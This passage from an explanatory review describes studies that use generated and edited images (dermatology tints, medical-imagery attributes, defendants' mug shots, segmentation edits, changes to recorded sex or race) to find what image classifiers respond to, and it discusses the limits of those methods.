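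In most pairs, the dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion, which four of the classifiers treated as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm when given dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a special magnifier, which were not in its training data. The dermatologists also noted differences in the skin around the lesion, such as hair, brown spots, skin grooves and a pink tint. Most of these differences would have been hard to identify from a heat map, because a tint covers the whole image and pigment occupies the same area as the lesion's other features.

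The team tested only the pink tint experimentally. Software can shift a photograph's colour without changing anything else, so they shifted the colour of 20,260 real dermoscopic images by various amounts and ran all five classifiers on them. The outputs changed in the direction the dermatologists' notes had indicated. Pinker images lowered the output of one academic model, DeepDerm, by up to 0.17 and raised that of the app Scanoma. Lighting or camera settings that alter an image's colour could therefore change a diagnosis.

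This result directly supports only the tint, though DeGrave and colleagues take it as confirmation of the other attributes too. There is reason to take those seriously, because the generator was trained to make changes that affect the classifier. But if the generator tends to remove hair whenever it lightens a lesion, the dermatologists will list both changes, and shifting the colour can't show that the hair had no effect. The team says no available technique could reliably change an attribute such as the pigment pattern on its own.

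In the malignant versions, the skin around the lesion was often darker, especially for the classifier modelled on the competition winner, which was trained only on light skin. The classifiers may be responding to skin tone itself or to poor lighting, and the edited images don't show which. Either could lead to false alarms for patients with dark skin, since cameras are often tuned to light skin.

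### Attributes interpreted by a panel

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, studied more tasks but ran fewer checks. They trained classifiers for eight tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. For each classifier, they then trained an image generator whose internal settings were meant to capture what the classifier responds to. A program changed one setting at a time across many images and kept the settings that most often moved the classifier's output by more than 0.15. It discarded settings that raised the output for some images and lowered it for others, so the method would miss a feature if the direction of its effect depends on the patient.

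A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists described each of the remaining changes and proposed reasons for it. The table lists some of them.

| Output that rose | Change in the image | Evidence for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Doctors use this sign |
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Earlier studies report the link |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | The same change raised the output for female sex |
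| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margin | Diabetes is linked to disease of the eyelid glands |
| Male sex | More visible vessels behind the retina | None, and earlier studies suggest the opposite |
| Black patient | Lower collarbones on the X-ray | The dataset's racial mix differed by type of X-ray |

The first two rows are a check on the method, because they show that it found signs doctors already knew. Eyeliner is a plausible shortcut because women more often wear it and more often have low haemoglobin, but the study didn't add eyeliner to real photographs or count how often it appeared in them.

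Only the collarbone finding led to a reported check of the dataset. Bedridden patients usually have their X-ray taken from the front, which makes the collarbones appear higher. The panel expected more such images among Black patients, who are hospitalised more often, and so expected higher collarbones to raise the output, but they lowered it. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a later summary also titled *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, report that the team confirmed that the racial mix of this dataset differed between the two types of X-ray in the direction that fits the result. The classifier could therefore have learned the shortcut, but the check does not establish that it did.

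The panel was surprised more than once, and each time it found a possible reason in how the data were collected. For instance, a pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the model's output for high blood sugar. The panel suggested that the screening programme had referred its sickest older patients elsewhere. That may be true, but the panel could also have explained the opposite effect, so its explanation needs a further test before anyone relies on it.

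Lang and colleagues call these results hypotheses and say the method can't establish causes. Their paper links the output "abnormal" to over-exposed chest X-rays in one place and to under-exposed ones in another, so anyone checking this finding would have to test both.

### Defendants' photographs and judges' decisions

In an economics study, *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) named a feature and then tested it on real cases. They wanted to know what influences American judges when they decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

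A network was trained on mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict whether a judge would jail the defendant. The photograph alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that the study's best model could predict. Jailing rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between defendants in the top and bottom quarters of the network's output, but by only 4.8 points between those accused of violent and nonviolent crimes. Age, sex, race, skin colour and facial features known from psychology together explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's output, so most of what it had learned remained unidentified.

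To find out what the network was responding to, the researchers used a generative model to morph a face in two directions, one that raised the network's output and one that lowered it. Comparing pairs of real faces would have worked less well, because two people differ in many ways that have nothing to do with jail.

The researchers worried that a creative person can see a pattern in anything, as in an inkblot test, so they had other people interpret the morphs. They paid online participants to guess which face in a pair had the higher predicted risk, and told them after each guess whether they were right. The participants' accuracy started only slightly above chance and soon reached nearly 70%. When they then described the difference between the faces, many independently said that one looked better groomed. The researchers then made new morphs that did not differ in grooming, and participants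 named a second feature, a fuller or heavier face.

So far, the study had shown that people could describe the morphs, but their descriptions could still have been wrong about the network. For example, if the generator brightened the background whenever it tidied the hair, and the network responded only to the background, participants could have named the hair and still guessed well.

The researchers therefore asked a separate group of people to rate real photographs for grooming. The ratings correlated with the network's output. In the example, that would happen only if tidy hair and bright backgrounds also went together in real photographs. They then compared the ratings with the judges' decisions. The jailing rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the quarter with the heaviest faces than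 for the quarter with the least heavy. Both relationships remained after controlling for demographics and the known facial features.

The earlier tests examined only the network, but a comparison with judges' actual decisions can show whether a named feature also matters outside it. Those decisions also don't depend on the generator. The comparison matters because a network that imitates judges can respond to features that no judge responds to, just as the flare networks' outputs for drawn discs described the networks and not the Sun. This network imitated judges far from perfectly: given one jailed and one released defendant, it ranked them correctly only 62.5% of the time.

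The real cases don't show that grooming causes release, since well-groomed defendants may differ in other ways that judges notice. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that the two features merely stood in for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which people acting as judges saw criminal records alongside faces randomly morphed to look more or less groomed. Participants jailed defendants more often when the face looked less groomed. Random assignment rules out differences between defendants, but the morphs may have changed more than grooming, and the participants weren't judges. Because the real cases and the experiment have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone, though the researchers say that establishing a cause is beyond their study.

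### Edited photographs for segmentation models

A segmentation model assigns every pixel of a photograph to a class, such as road, bus or sky. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models on edited photographs. This audit has an advantage over the medical ones, because the right output for an edited image is known if the edit leaves the outlines in place. For example, a bus painted red covers the same pixels as before, so those pixels should still be labelled bus.

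To change the colour or material of an object, or the weather or style of the whole scene, one program writes a caption for the photograph, another changes a single attribute in the caption, and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match. To change the size or position of an object, the software rescales or moves it, fills in the background behind it, and moves the labels with the object.

Edits that spill over the edge of an object are a serious problem here because every pixel counts toward the model's score. Yin and colleagues use the object's known outline to confine the edit. They then discard low-quality images and use another segmentation model to exclude damaged regions from the scoring. This last step could make the benchmark too easy. If the other model fails because a region is hard to segment rather than because the edit is faulty, that region drops out of the test, which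 most helps models with similar weaknesses.

In these tests, large *open-vocabulary* models, which accept any class name as text and are trained on huge datasets, handled changes in size and position no better than models with a fixed list of classes. Two common training techniques, cutting patches out of images and pasting patches between them, helped little against changes in colour, material, style or weather. Training on the edited images improved performance on both ordinary and off-distribution images, which is some evidence that the edits contain useful variation and not just artefacts.

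Real photographs could confirm some of these findings more directly. The ACDC dataset contains labelled street scenes in bad weather, so researchers can compare how models rank on real fog and on generated fog, as Stammel and colleagues did with scanners. The comparison is harder for changes of material, because photographs of objects such as wooden buses are rare.

### Changing a person's recorded sex or race

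Tests for discrimination often change one attribute and keep the rest the same. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, cites an experiment in which university staff received applications for a job as laboratory manager that were identical except for the name, and favoured "John" over "Jennifer". One could try the same with an image model by editing the sex or race of the person in the picture.

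Critics such as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anyone can change an attribute like sex or race on its own. A patient can be scanned on a different machine and still be the same patient, but there is no comparable procedure for these attributes. To make a woman's chest X-ray look like a man's, someone has to decide whether to change only the breast tissue or also the size of the ribcage, the posture and the diseases that are more common in men. Each choice gives a different image and possibly a different output. More data wouldn't show which choice is right, because that depends on what we mean by sex.

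Lang and colleagues found that more visible bones raised the model's output for "Black patient", possibly because of differences in bone density. Their panel declined to call this a biological difference, since race is a social category and bone density can also reflect a person's surroundings and living conditions. An image editor that changes race but holds bone density fixed treats bone density as separate from race, while one that changes both treats the effects of those conditions as part of race. An auditor could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is unfair to Black patients, depending on which editor they use.

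Stammel and colleagues respond by not claiming to isolate an effect of biological sex. They write that their edits of recorded sex measure how a classifier responds to anything in the images that correlates with recorded sex, including differences in how the X-rays were taken and possible shortcuts. This is reasonable for their purpose, because a hospital that wants to know how a classifier trained on men will perform on women cares about everything that differs between the two groups. The job application results can be read in a similarly modest way, as measuring how staff responded to a changed name rather than to a person's sex.

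The reply doesn't help an auditor who wants to claim that a classifier gave a particular patient a worse result because she is a woman. The auditor still has to state which features count as part of being a woman and defend that choice. A narrower claim about a feature that can be changed separately, such as eyeliner or a pink tint, avoids this problem but doesn't establish whether the model's response to that feature is unfair to anyone.

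Even for whole groups, the edits of recorded sex predicted results less reliably than the edits of the scanner. They gave the right direction for 83% of the classifiers, compared with 100% for the scanner edits. They reflected the drop in performance when classifiers moved from women to men, but neither the edited images nor the simple changes consistently matched the real results when classifiers moved from men to women.
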